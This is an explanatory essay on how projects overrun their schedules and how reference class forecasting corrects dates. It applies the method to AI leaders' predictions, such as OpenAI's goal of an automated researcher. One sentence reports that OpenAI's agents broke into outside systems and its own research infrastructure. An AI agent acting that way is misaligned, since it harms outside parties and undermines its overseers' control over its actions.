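Early plans also slip because the product changes as engineers learn what it requires. *An Assessment of the Inherent Optimism in Early Conceptual Designs* (Freaner, Bitten and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of STEREO, a NASA mission with two spacecraft that observe the Sun. The 1997 concept allowed 40 months for development and a mass of 211 kilograms for each spacecraft. Development took 70 months, and each spacecraft weighed 630 kilograms at launch.

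The ratio of the two development times is 1.75, but this leaves out any wait before development began. STEREO launched in 2006, more than eight years after the concept report, so a scientist who read the report and expected data within four years would have waited more than twice that long.

Freaner and colleagues compared ten missions, including STEREO, with their plans at the start of preliminary design. The average schedule overrun was 36%, and the average spacecraft gained 43% in mass. More than half of that gain came after the preliminary design was finished. NASA normally sets its official baseline at that point, so the baseline misses much of the growth in a design.

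They also cite an average overrun of 21.5%, beyond the reserves in the plans, for 40 NASA missions from 1992 to 2007. The average for the ten missions may be higher because the researchers measured from an earlier plan, but with so few missions, the choice of sample could also explain the difference.

### Comparison with construction

Ranking the samples by their mean slip factor puts research and construction projects side by side:

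| Type of work | Projects | Mean slip factor | Median slip factor | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA programs begun at TRL 4 | about 6 | 1.78 | – | Dubos and colleagues |
| Nuclear plants | – | 1.65 | – | Flyvbjerg and Budzier |
| Air Force research programs | 43 | 1.63 | 1.33 | Ritschel and colleagues |
| NASA programs begun at TRL 5 | about 6 | 1.57 | – | Dubos and colleagues |
| NASA missions, from preliminary design | 10 | 1.36 | – | Freaner and colleagues |
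| Major weapon programs | more than 200 | 1.31 | 1.15 | Dwyer |
| Railways | 133 | 1.28 | 1.20 | Oxford Global Projects |
| NASA missions, 1992–2007 | 40 | 1.22 | – | Freaner and colleagues |
| NASA programs begun at TRL 6 | about 6 | 1.20 | – | Dubos and colleagues |
| Roads | 340 | 1.20 | 1.11 | Oxford Global Projects |
| NASA programs begun at TRL 7 | about 6 | 1.19 | – | Dubos and colleagues |
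| NASA programs begun at TRL 8 | about 6 | 1.07 | – | Dubos and colleagues |

NASA programs that began with a tested prototype were about as late as road projects, while those that began with components in a laboratory were about as late as nuclear plants. Small differences in the table mean little, because the baselines differ and the means for railways and roads leave out the fastest and slowest 5% of projects.

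Delay therefore tends to grow as work moves towards research, but the type of project matters about as much. Nuclear reactors have produced electricity for decades, yet nuclear plants overrun more than NASA programs begun at TRL 5. However, a new reactor design is arguably immature even if the physics is not, and the same applies to other products that combine familiar parts in a new way.

When a date depends on a new technology, it helps to know which tests the least mature essential part has passed. If that part has worked only in a laboratory, an average slip factor of 1.6 to 1.8 is more realistic than the 1.2 for a tested prototype. Individual projects will vary widely around these averages.

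All of these efforts had a defined product, such as a spacecraft, a weapon or a contracted piece of research, and most of the sampled efforts were finished or nearly finished. As with weapon programs, the chance of failure needs a separate estimate.

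## Building a forecast from finished projects

*Reference class forecasting* uses the delays of past projects to forecast when a new one will finish. The forecaster collects finished projects similar to the new one, calculates how far each overran its schedule, and extends the new schedule by a percentage taken from those overruns. The forecaster doesn't need to predict what will go wrong. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) stresses that the method makes the cost estimate more realistic but doesn't make the project cheaper. Likewise, a more realistic schedule doesn't make the project finish sooner. The paper also considers comparisons of time more reliable than comparisons of cost, because costs have to be corrected for inflation, exchange rates and financing terms.

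### Origin and first official use

The method comes from a paper on intuitive prediction that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. An earlier version written for the US Defense Department's research agency, *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), points out that a building is finished on time only if no delivery is late, nobody strikes and the weather is normal. Each problem may be unlikely, but the chance that at least one occurs can be high. With ten independent problems, each 10% likely, it is 65%. Planners who add a margin for such problems usually add too little, because they start from their original estimate and don't adjust it enough. Kahneman and Tversky's remedy was the outside view, which they then called the external approach.

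They offered their procedure as a suggestion and said that nobody had evaluated it systematically. They also thought that some questions, such as when scientists would find an effective cure for leukaemia, had almost no useful past cases.

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells Kahneman's own example. A team writing a school curriculum in Israel guessed that it would need another 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's expert on curriculum development how similar teams had done. He recalled that about 40% had given up and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and finished eight years later, more than three times its longest estimate. The expert's figures came from memory, so the example illustrates the method but is a weak test of it. But his answer included the chance of failure, which a table of slip factors for finished projects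 leaves out.

Britain was the first country to use the method officially. In 2003 the Treasury told departments to correct estimates of cost, benefits and duration using data from past projects. The transport ministry hired Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI to calculate uplifts, and from August 2004 local authorities had to apply them when they asked for money. Flyvbjerg (2004), in *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning*, explains that the uplifts covered only cost because there were too few data to calculate them for duration.

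The Department for Transport published figures on project duration in 2020, but its *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* (2024) still set standard uplifts only for cost. Planners therefore have much more experience correcting budgets this way than correcting dates.

### A six-year railway, step by step

Suppose the owner of a new railway has just approved its construction and plans to open it in six years. A forecaster would work through five steps:

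1. Choose the reference class. The obvious one is the 133 railways in the Department for Transport's 2020 study.
2. Obtain the distribution of their overruns. The median was 20%, the mean 28% and the P80 61%.
3. Decide how much risk of missing the date is acceptable.
4. Read off the uplift for that risk and apply it to the plan.
5. Adjust the result for anything known about this railway that makes it different from the others.

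The median gives 7.2 years, with a 50% risk of missing the date. Reducing that risk to 20% means using the P80, which gives 9.7 years. The mean gives 7.7 years.

A project has an even chance of staying below the median overrun, but the 2004 guidance says this of the mean. The two are equal in a symmetrical distribution. With delays, a few very long ones usually raise the mean above the median, so a railway has a better than even chance of opening within 7.7 years. An example in the same guidance, which Flyvbjerg repeated in 2006, also uses the wrong uplift. Adding 57% to a budget of £300 million for 80% certainty gives £471 million, but the example gives £504 million, which is the result of adding the 68% uplift for 90% certainty.

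The planned duration has to cover the same span as those in the reference class. The 2020 study measured from approval to the planned opening, so the six years should be measured that way too. If the owner has already added an unusually large reserve for delays, applying the full uplift would count part of the risk twice.

The last step is the most dangerous because it lets the planners' optimism back into the forecast. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) notes that the method starts by assuming a project will do no better or worse than similar ones did. Flyvbjerg would allow a lower uplift only with evidence that the planners estimate significantly better than their colleagues on past projects did.

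Kahneman and Tversky had a more flexible rule. They argued that an estimate should lie between the average for the class and the value suggested by the details of the case, and that it should be closer to the average when such details are poor predictors. In symbols:

corrected estimate = class average + *r* × (estimate from the details − class average)

Here *r* ranges from 0, if estimates based on project details have had no relation to outcomes, to 1, if they have predicted outcomes perfectly. Suppose the railway's engineers expect it to take 6.3 years because the ground is easy to build on. If *r* is 0.2, the corrected estimate is 7.7 + 0.2 × (6.3 − 7.7), or about 7.4 years. The good ground brings the forecast forward by about three months instead of the 17 months implied by the engineers' estimate.

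### Broad and narrow classes

A broad class contains more projects, but they may have little in common with the new one. A narrow class is more similar but may be too small to show how bad delays can get. There is often more than one reasonable choice. If the six-year railway were an underground line in Britain, a forecaster could compare it with railways, with bridges and tunnels, or only with British railways:

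| Reference class | Projects | Median | Mean | P80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways worldwide | 133 | 7.2 years | 7.7 years | 9.7 years |
| Bridges and tunnels worldwide | 54 | 6.2 years | 7.0 years | 8.4 years |
| British railways | 8 | 6.5 years | 6.5 years | 7.0 years |

Both worldwide classes are defensible, since the line is a railway and most of it is a tunnel, but their P80 dates are 15 months apart. For costs, the Department for Transport recommends splitting such a project into parts, giving each part its own uplift and adding the results. Adding doesn't work for dates, because builders work on several parts at once and the line can't open until the last one is ready. It seems better to report both forecasts, and to use the later one if missing the date would be expensive.

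The British reference class gives the most attractive forecast but is much too small. The minimum in the 2004 guidance was ten projects. Oxford Global Projects recommends 20 to 30 and advises British planners to use worldwide data when they have fewer than 20 domestic cases.

Even 20 projects give only a rough P80, which is the 16th smallest overrun in a sample of that size. In random samples of 20 from a large population, the 16th smallest overrun falls between the population's 60th and 90th percentiles about nine times out of ten. With 133 projects, the range narrows to roughly the 74th to the 85th percentile. The median of a small class is also uncertain, but a few extreme projects affect it less than the P80.

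### Statistical tests for combining classes

Oxford Global Projects used statistical tests to decide which projects to combine. Its main test, the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, ranks the projects from two groups together by overrun and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. It produces a p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if both groups came from the same population. Statisticians conventionally treat a p-value below 0.05 as evidence of a real difference.

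The consultants kept bridges and tunnels in one class because comparing their delays gave a p-value of 1.00. They had raised their p-values to allow for the number of tests they ran, and 1.00 is the highest possible value, so this result doesn't show that the delays matched perfectly. They also combined British and foreign railways because the p-value for that comparison was 0.24.

But with only eight British railways, the test could easily miss a real difference. The problem is clearer for roads, where the seven British projects had a median overrun of zero and a P80 of 5%, against 11% and 57% worldwide, with a p-value of 0.08. The consultants recommended the worldwide class, which is sensible because seven roads provide very little evidence about rare long delays. But the test didn't show that British roads are as late as foreign ones.

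The choice of test matters too. For the cost of British and foreign roads, the Wilcoxon test also gave a p-value of 0.08, but three other tests gave 0.001 or less. The Wilcoxon test mainly detects whether one group's overruns are generally larger, so it can miss a difference in their spread. Someone estimating a P80 should also compare the upper parts of the distributions.

Forecasters combine projects of different lengths by dividing each delay by the planned duration, which assumes that delay scales with duration. *Emerge of scaling in project schedules* (2023) objects that they give no argument for this assumption. Delay might instead depend on the number of activities in the plan or on their combined length. If it depends on the number of activities, two six-year railways could need quite different uplifts because one has many more activities.

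Kahneman and Tversky gave a reason for expressing cost overruns as percentages. Development projects in different technologies may have little in common except how realistic their planners were, and the percentage overrun measures that. This makes comparisons possible but doesn't prove that delay grows in proportion to planned duration. Still, people outside a project rarely know how many activities its plan contains, so planned duration is usually the best number they have to divide the delay by.

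### Choosing the acceptable risk

As a rule of thumb, Oxford Global Projects suggests the median as a low allowance, the 65th percentile as a middle one and the 80th percentile as a high one. Owners of many projects can often budget at the median, but this is riskier for dates, because a railway that opens a year early in one city doesn't help passengers waiting for a late one in another.

The right percentile for a date depends on the cost of being wrong in each direction. Suppose a city will run replacement buses until the railway opens and has to book them in advance. Each month of buses that it booked but didn't need costs £10,000. Each month of buses that it has to hire at short notice costs an extra £40,000. Booking one more month is worthwhile as long as

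(chance that the railway is still not open) × £40,000 > (chance that it is already open) × £10,000

The two sides are equal when the railway has an 80% chance of being open, so the city should plan for the P80. In general, the best percentile is the cost of the project finishing later than planned, divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of it finishing earlier than planned. If the two costs are equal, the best percentile is the median.

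### Bottom-up risk analysis

Large projects usually also do a bottom-up risk analysis. Staff list everything that might cause a delay and estimate how likely each problem is and how much time it would add. A computer then runs a *Monte Carlo simulation*, which simulates the project thousands of times with different problems occurring each time and gives the spread of completion dates. Its percentiles look just like those from a reference class, but they usually come from the staff's own judgment.

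Oxford Global Projects considers a reference class more reliable early in a project and a bottom-up analysis more informative later. The right time to switch depends on how well defined the project is and how well the organization can do such analysis. The British government's infrastructure agency advises against switching while the project has significant options open. The Department for Transport adds that even a project with well-identified risks needs some general uplift for unforeseen ones.

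The consultants recommend running both analyses. If the six-year railway's risk analysis gives a P80 of 6.5 years and finished railways give 9.7, the staff should be able to explain the difference. If they can't, their list of risks is probably incomplete.

### Tests on time

*Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) compared the method with two common alternatives, Monte Carlo simulation and *earned value management*. Earned value management compares the work finished so far with the plan and assumes that the rest will go either as planned or at the current pace. Reference class forecasting performed best for both time and cost, judged mainly by the average percentage error of the forecasts. The comparison used 56 construction projects, according to the Department for Transport's study.

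The reference class forecasts were also the most stable, but this is because they were made before each project began and never changed. They did best in the early stages, which is more useful because there is still time to act on a forecast then.

In 2017 the same two researchers tested a combined method on 23 construction projects. The method updates the forecast as work proceeds and gives more weight to recent progress. When they used similar past projects to set that weight, the duration forecasts were 13.9% more accurate than those from the best earned value method. The ideal weight for each project, which nobody knows in advance, would have improved accuracy by 14.8%, so setting the weight from past projects achieved nearly all of the possible improvement.

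Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam, in *Reference Class Forecasting to improve time and cost forecasts*, looked at how similar the projects in a class should be. They asked 76 project managers what makes projects similar, then used the six best properties to build classes from 52 real projects. For time, their preliminary results were as follows:

| Properties used to define the class | Change in accuracy | Change in accuracy with an extra margin for variation |
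|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.2 points | −9.2 points |
| 2 | +2.5 | −7.8 |
| 3 | +3.6 | −7.5 |
| 4 | +4.1 | −6.0 |
| 5 | +6.9 | −4.2 |
| 6 | +6.6 | −3.6 |
| Average | +4.3 | −6.4 |

The forecasts improved as more properties were used to define the classes, up to five. But even with only two values per property, five properties would create 32 classes, so 52 projects would average fewer than two per class, which conflicts with the advice to use at least 20. A very narrow class may well be good enough for estimating a typical delay, but it can't provide a useful P80. The best number of properties might also differ in another sample.

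Adding a margin for variation made the forecasts worse, which Servranckx and colleagues think may be because it corrected too much. This result doesn't count against using the P80. Most projects finish before their P80 date, so it will usually be further from the actual finish date than the median is. A fair test of a P80 is whether about 80% of new projects meet it.

All three studies suggest that the method improves duration forecasts, but the gains are modest in the two with published figures. Mario Vanhoucke is an author of all three, so confirmation from other researchers would be valuable. It is unclear how well results from ordinary construction projects apply to spacecraft or weapons.

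The 2020 study also cites research on nine British offshore wind farms as evidence that the method makes projects more likely to finish on time. That research recommended extending a new wind farm's schedule by 30%. A later version with ten wind farms found that this extension would give about a 60% chance of meeting the date. But any project is more likely to meet a later date, so this doesn't show that the forecast was accurate.

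### Tests on cost

There are more tests on cost, and some are larger. In a study of 420 building projects in Turkey, researchers used three quarters of the projects to calculate uplifts and tested them on the rest. The uplifts made the cost forecasts more accurate and worked best on rough estimates made before the design. Once detailed designs were available, other methods, including simple regression, worked better.

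Servranckx and colleagues found that the method improved cost forecasts by an average of 2.6 points and time forecasts by 4.3. In the 2017 test, using past projects improved cost forecasts more, by about 22%, compared with 13.9% for duration forecasts. So these studies don't settle whether the method works better for time or for cost.

Other studies of reference class forecasting are less favourable. For infrastructure projects in Saudi Arabia, a model based on the causes of past overruns was more accurate, and budgets set with the reference class still tended to be too low. A study of 65 projects at a chemical company concluded that the method suits only large projects that fall into uniform groups. *The C-BA method*, by Mariani, Cellerino and colleagues, cites a 2024 study of infrastructure in which reference class forecasting was the worst way of setting a reserve when the class was not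 specific enough.

Oxford Global Projects concludes that the method beats the alternatives only if the projects are large enough, similar enough and numerous enough. It found that forecasters got the best results overall when they combined data from past projects with a bottom-up analysis.

### The Edinburgh tram

The first recorded use of the British uplifts was for a tram line in Edinburgh in October 2004. Its promoter estimated a basic cost of £255 million and added 25% for risk and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. The engineering firm Arup reviewed the plan for the Scottish Parliament and applied the official uplifts for rail. Its estimates were £357 million at the median and £400 million at the P80, and it warned that even these were probably too low because the plans were at an early stage.

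The tram later went far over budget. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2018) shows that the project had reduced its uplift and then dropped it, so the overrun doesn't mean that the uplifts failed. In 2005 the planners classified the tram as standard civil engineering, which gave a starting uplift of 44%. The study behind this figure had only three standard civil engineering projects, all of them roads. The planners then cut the uplift to 24% because they had made progress in managing 237 identified risks, although they couldn't yet know whether their measures would work.

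The final business case of December 2007 had no separate uplift. It relied on a Monte Carlo simulation, which gave 90% certainty that a 15% allowance would be enough. The official uplift for rail projects at that level of certainty was 68%. The tram eventually cost 52% more than planned after adjusting for inflation, which was above the official median uplift of 40% but within the P80 uplift of 57%.

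The planners defended their approach by saying that 90% certainty was stricter than the guidance required. Flyvbjerg and Budzier found that it was less strict, since the simulation gave a reserve of £51.6 million and the guidance would have required about £72.6 million. They concluded that the risk analysis had probably increased the project's optimism instead of reducing it. Flyvbjerg is judging a project that disregarded his own uplifts, but the calculation uses the project's figures.

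The schedule was even more optimistic. A risk review in 2007 put the possible delay at 21 days, again with 90% certainty. Yet the project's earlier comparison with other tram and light rail schemes had found typical delays of three to six months. The line was due to open in 2011 and opened in May 2014, on a shorter route than planned.

A better uplift for time would have helped but might not have been enough. Construction was supposed to take 39 months. The Treasury's guidance at the time suggested starting with a 25% uplift for unusual civil engineering, which would have added about ten months. The P80 for railways in the 2020 data would have added about two years, still well short of the actual delay. One project in five should miss its P80 date even if the forecast is perfectly calibrated, so a single case can't show that the method is wrong.

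### NASA's 70% rule

Since 2009, NASA has also generally required large projects to adopt a budget and schedule that give them a 70% chance of meeting both. The chance of meeting the date alone should therefore be at least 70%.

NASA's recent results look worse than they should if projects had a 70% chance of meeting their original dates. Only one of the four projects that completed development during GAO's 2026 review did so. At 70%, three or more would be late only about 8% of the time, but four projects are too few for a firm conclusion.

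The 70% normally comes from a simulation of the project's own schedule, costs and list of risks, which is probably a weakness. As in Edinburgh, the simulation can't include problems the staff haven't thought of, and it may underestimate the ones they have. A date with 70% certainty from such a simulation is therefore not the same as a date that allows enough time to cover the delays in 70% of similar projects. A reader who sees a confidence level attached to a date needs to know which of the two it is.

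### Objections to the method

Critics object that the choice of class is subjective. Mariani and colleagues cite a case study of an infrastructure project in which experts chose the comparison projects using their own biased judgment. This is a serious problem because a planner who wants an early date can look for a class that supports it. Edinburgh's planners did something similar when they compared a tram with roads. Statistical tests help only a little, because a small class will rarely differ significantly from any other. A better safeguard is for someone with no stake in the project to choose the class before seeing the overruns, and to publish the results for any reasonable alternative.

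Some of the criticisms are less convincing. The official British guidance has given uplifts for different levels of certainty since 2004, but two of the studies cited by Mariani and colleagues criticize the method for producing a single uplift instead of a range for different levels of risk.

A more practical worry is that projects will use up whatever time or money the uplift gives them. Flyvbjerg acknowledged this in the original guidance and recommended tight contracts, careful cost control and making local authorities pay part of any overrun. An owner can also keep part of the financial reserve outside the project managers' control and hold them to an earlier date than the official commitment, as NASA did with the X-59. The worry doesn't apply to outsiders who correct a date for their own use, because the project's managers never learn of the extra time.

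Planners may also adapt by lowering their estimates when they expect an uplift. Flyvbjerg suggests holding them accountable through independent reviews, stopping projects with inflated forecasts, and even criminal penalties for people who consistently produce misleading ones. Regularly adding recent projects to the class would also help, because the uplift would then reflect how planners behave now. Someone using an older class should check whether the new plan already contains an uplift that the plans in the class did not.

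Lavagnon Ika and his colleagues, whose work Mariani and colleagues summarize, raise a deeper objection. Ika's group argues that very large projects face unknown problems, which statistics about known risks can't describe, and suggests simple rules of thumb for such cases. However, past overruns already reflect unforeseen problems as well as known risks. The objection is much stronger when a project could fail in ways that none of the past projects could, or when hardly any similar projects exist. Flyvbjerg himself accepts that it is harder to find the right class of past projects for a new, unfamiliar technology.

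## Correcting a date announced by a technology leader

People outside a company rarely see its plans, but they usually know when its leader announced a date and what that date was. With a slip factor from past projects, they can calculate a more realistic date:

corrected date = announcement date + slip factor × (target date − announcement date)

Suppose a company announces in January 2027 that a product will be ready in January 2029. The plan is 24 months long. If similar projects took 1.5 times as long as planned, this one should take 36 months and be ready in January 2030.

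The rule assumes that the speaker has a plan and that people can agree on when it has succeeded. Many public statements about AI fail at least one of these conditions, so both are worth checking before applying the rule.

### Commitments, goals, forecasts and "as early as" remarks

A *commitment* is a date that an organization has promised to someone who can hold it to account, such as a customer or a legislature. A *goal* is a date that a team is trying to meet, and managers often set it early on purpose. NASA sets both for the same project, as it did for the X-59. According to GAO, both dates include reserves, but the commitment includes more. Most slip factors compare actual dates with official plans, so they suit commitments best. They also work for goals, though goals will probably slip by more.

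A *median forecast* is the date by which the speaker thinks success is 50% likely. A careful forecaster has already allowed for delay, so the slip factor should be 1 unless their earlier forecasts ran late.

An *"as early as" remark* gives only the near end of a range, so the rule doesn't work for it. Suppose a researcher sees a 10% chance of a breakthrough within two years and a 50% chance within six. She could truthfully say that it might come in as little as two years. Multiplying that by 1.6 gives 3.2 years, far earlier than her median estimate of six.

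### What AI leaders have announced

OpenAI has set the most precise date. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The March 2028 date is a goal rather than a commitment, since Altman added that the company might "totally fail", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

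Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, compares "powerful AI" to a country of geniuses in a data centre. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he wrote that it could be as little as one to two years away but might also be considerably further out, which is an "as early as" remark. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes a firmer prediction from the same essay, that AI will be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years if it keeps improving exponentially.

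Around June 2026, Amodei wrote that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws, which relate AI's abilities to computing power, held for another year or two. A reader has to estimate separately how likely the laws are to hold. If there is a 70% chance that they hold, and an 80% chance of powerful AI if they do, the chance that both happen is 56%.

In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told the Wall Street Journal that he expected *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) in two to three years, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). By AGI he means a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. He gave no odds, so it is unclear whether two to three years is his median. If it is, the forecast needs no correction and points to October 2028 to October 2029. If it is closer to a plan, multiplying the wait by a slip factor of 1.2 moves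 the range to between March 2029 and May 2030.

| Speaker | Date of statement | Prediction | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman and Pachocki, OpenAI | October 2025 | Automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Goal |
| Amodei, Anthropic | 26 January 2026 | Powerful AI in as little as 1–2 years | "As early as" remark |
| Amodei, Anthropic | About June 2026 | Powerful AI likely if scaling laws hold for 1–2 more years | Conditional forecast |
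| OpenAI | 6 September 2026 | Automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Goal, repeated |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | October 2026 | AGI in 2–3 years | Forecast without odds |

Elon Musk has predicted that his company xAI will match its rivals "this year" and then move far ahead of them, according to a headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Nobody can correct this prediction, because it doesn't specify what xAI would have to achieve.

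The speaker's own words are the best source for the date, since headlines often change it. In February 2025, Amodei predicted a "country of geniuses" in 2026 or 2027, but the headline of AI News' *Anthropic CEO* gave the date as "by 2026". Headlines can also change what was predicted. The headline of TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* turned OpenAI's automated AI researcher into "full-blown AGI researchers".

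### Deciding what counts as arrival

In September 2026, OpenAI released the model GPT-6 Astra. Fried (2026) writes in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI. Seven weeks later, Hassabis still put AGI two to three years away.

Brockman and Hassabis may disagree more about what "AGI" means than about what AI can do. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes Brockman calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Hassabis has a much harder test in mind. In early 2025 he asked Kantrowitz whether an AI system could have come up with relativity from what Einstein knew at the time. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he now proposes an "Einstein Test".

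The choice of definition can matter more than any slip factor. In the same 2025 interview, Hassabis predicted AGI in three to five years. Brockman judges that it arrived after about 20 months, less than half the time Hassabis expected, but it hasn't arrived by Hassabis's own test.

OpenAI's goal for March 2028 has a similar problem, because the company has described it in several ways. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* reports that Pachocki originally described the goal as a fully autonomous system that could run independent research projects. The wording was much softer by June 2026, when Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that AI systems "may" do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028, alongside its human researchers.

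In September OpenAI returned to the stronger term, "automated AI researcher". *Research acceleration* (2026) reports strong progress towards the goal of building one by March 2028, but describes a system that works under human supervision. By mid-August, OpenAI's research agents were already running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. One could argue that OpenAI had already met the June version of its goal, although running time is not the same as useful work.

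A reader who wants to track this goal should therefore write down a test now. One possible test is whether a system can choose a research question, run the experiments and report a sound new result without people steering it, as judged by researchers outside OpenAI. OpenAI's systems were far from passing that test in September 2026. People still set the company's research priorities and decided which results to pursue, and high-level planning made up only a tiny share of what the agents produced.

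### OpenAI's two goals

OpenAI seems to have met its goal of building an AI research intern on time, which gives a slip factor of about 1.0. On 6 September 2026, about ten months after announcing the goal, the company reported that it had succeeded "according to our measurements". *‘We now have an AI research intern’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman repeated this at the company's developer conference on 29 September.

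OpenAI judged its own success, though. It defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the preceding six months, among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of those that agents completed successfully had required human intervention at least once. This doesn't contradict the company's claim, since interns need supervision, but a stricter judge might have dated the success later.

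For the automated researcher, the interval from the end of October 2025 to March 2028 is 29 months. Three slip factors from finished projects give these dates:

| Slip factor | Comparison | Months from announcement | Corrected date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Typical railway | 35 | September 2028 | 6 months |
| 1.6 | Average Air Force research program; also the P80 for railways | 46 | September 2029 | 17 months |
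| 2.4 | SpaceX's crew capsule for NASA | 70 | August 2031 | 41 months |

The middle factor, 1.6, seems the most sensible starting point. It is about average for work that begins with technology proven only in a laboratory, and nobody had built an automated researcher when OpenAI set the goal. The capsule shows that a capable company can take much longer, but it is a single case. All three dates apply only if OpenAI eventually succeeds.

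Meeting the intern goal on time is a reason to lower the factor a little. Kahneman and Tversky's rule combines a class average with the details of a case, and the detail here is the intern's slip factor of 1.0. If that result deserves a weight of 0.2, the factor falls to 1.6 + 0.2 × (1.0 − 1.6), or 1.48, and the corrected date moves from September 2029 to May 2029. A higher weight would be hard to defend, because the intern was the nearer and easier of the two goals, and ITER also met its early milestones before falling years behind.

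OpenAI might also delay the researcher on purpose. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that Pachocki hopes for a slowdown in AI development. In summer 2026, OpenAI paused one form of training on its newest models for two weeks after its agents had broken into outside systems and its own research infrastructure. A two-week pause hardly affects a 29-month plan, but a long one would delay it substantially. Railway and spacecraft projects have rarely stopped because their builders feared the finished product, so past delays on those projects tell us little about this risk.

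### Near dates stay fairly near

Even the largest factor in the table delays OpenAI's goal by less than three and a half years. The project would have to take ten times as long as planned to delay the goal to 2050. Boeing's crew capsule, one of NASA's worst recent cases, has taken just over four times as long as planned so far, and the slowest dam Flyvbjerg and Budzier studied took about five times as long.

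Automated AI researchers may be decades away, but the usual lateness of projects is not a good argument for that. The claim needs other support, such as evidence that the approach cannot work or that it depends on a discovery nobody knows how to make.

The same slip factor adds much more time to a distant date than to a near one. A factor of 1.6 adds 17 months to a 29-month goal and 12 years to a 20-year plan. If two leaders name 2028 and 2045 for the same technology, correcting both dates this way widens the gap between them.

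### When a date passes

A forecast should change as time passes without success, because the quickest outcomes are no longer possible. If a project has already taken 1.5 times its planned duration, a forecaster should look only at past projects that took at least 1.5 times theirs. The median of their final slip factors is the new forecast for the project's slip factor.

This works well with plenty of data, but extreme delays are rare. Only about 35 of the 133 railways in the 2020 British study are likely to have passed 1.5, and about ten to have passed 2.0. The Department for Transport publishes the full curves in a workbook, *TAG* (2021), so a planner can read the percentiles directly. A forecaster who has only a median and a P80 can fit a curve instead.

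A common choice is the *lognormal* curve, in which the logarithm of the slip factor follows a bell curve. It never falls below zero and has a long tail of late projects. The median for railways is 1.2 and the P80 is 1.61. On a bell curve, the 80th percentile lies 0.84 standard deviations above the middle, so the spread of the logarithms is

ln(1.61 / 1.2) / 0.84 = 0.35

The curve is a decent fit, but it implies that 70% of railways open late, whereas the study found about 60%. Without the fastest and slowest 5%, the mean overrun is 25% on the curve and 28% in the data, so large overruns may be slightly more common than the curve implies.

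Revising the forecast at 1.5 takes three steps:

1. Find the share of projects that go past 1.5. Since ln(1.5 / 1.2) / 0.35 is 0.64, this point lies 0.64 standard deviations above the middle, and 26% of projects exceed it.
2. Halve that share, which gives 13%.
3. Find the slip factor that 13% of projects exceed, which is about 1.8.

A railway planned to take six years and still unfinished after nine would therefore most likely take about 10.7 years in total, with an even chance of taking longer.

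The answer depends on the shape of the tail. Suppose instead that the tail is fat, with an exponent of 2, so that beyond 1.5 the share of projects exceeding a slip factor *x* is proportional to 1/*x*². The share halves when *x* grows by a factor of √2, so the new median is 1.5 × 1.41, or about 2.1. The same railway would open after about 12.7 years.

| Time taken so far, divided by planned time | Median final slip factor, lognormal | Median final slip factor, fat tail |
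|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.4 | – |
| 1.2 | 1.5 | – |
| 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 2.0 | 2.25 | 2.8 |
| 3.0 | 3.25 | 4.2 |

With the lognormal curve, a project that has taken twice its planned time typically needs another quarter of the planned time to finish. With the fat-tailed curve, it typically needs another 83% of the planned time, and a project that has taken three times its planned time needs another 124%. So when the tail is fat, the longer a project has overrun, the more time it is likely to still need.

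The difference is even larger for extreme delays. Under the lognormal curve, a project that has passed 1.5 has about a one in 900 chance of passing 4, as Boeing's capsule did. Under the fat tail, the chance is about one in seven. One capsule isn't enough evidence to show which curve is right, and the exponent of 2 is assumed rather than fitted to data on delays. But the railway data give little reason to trust the lognormal curve for delays this long, so the fat tail is the safer choice for a forecaster who needs a cautious date.

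The same method works for OpenAI's goal. By December 2026 the company had used less than half of its 29 months, and almost no projects finish that early, so the forecast should hardly change. If March 2028 passes without an automated researcher, the lognormal median moves from September 2028 to February 2029. If there is still none by June 2029, when the project will have taken 1.5 times as long as planned, the median moves to February 2030, or to December 2030 with the fat tail. These dates use the railway data, where the typical factor is 1.2, and starting from 1.6 would give later dates.

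### Dates that leaders announce again

Leaders often repeat or replace a date, and applying the rule to the latest statement discards any delay that has already happened, just as a rebaseline does. If someone says every two years that a technology is two years away, a factor of 1.2 always gives a corrected date about 29 months after the latest statement, however many earlier dates have proved wrong.

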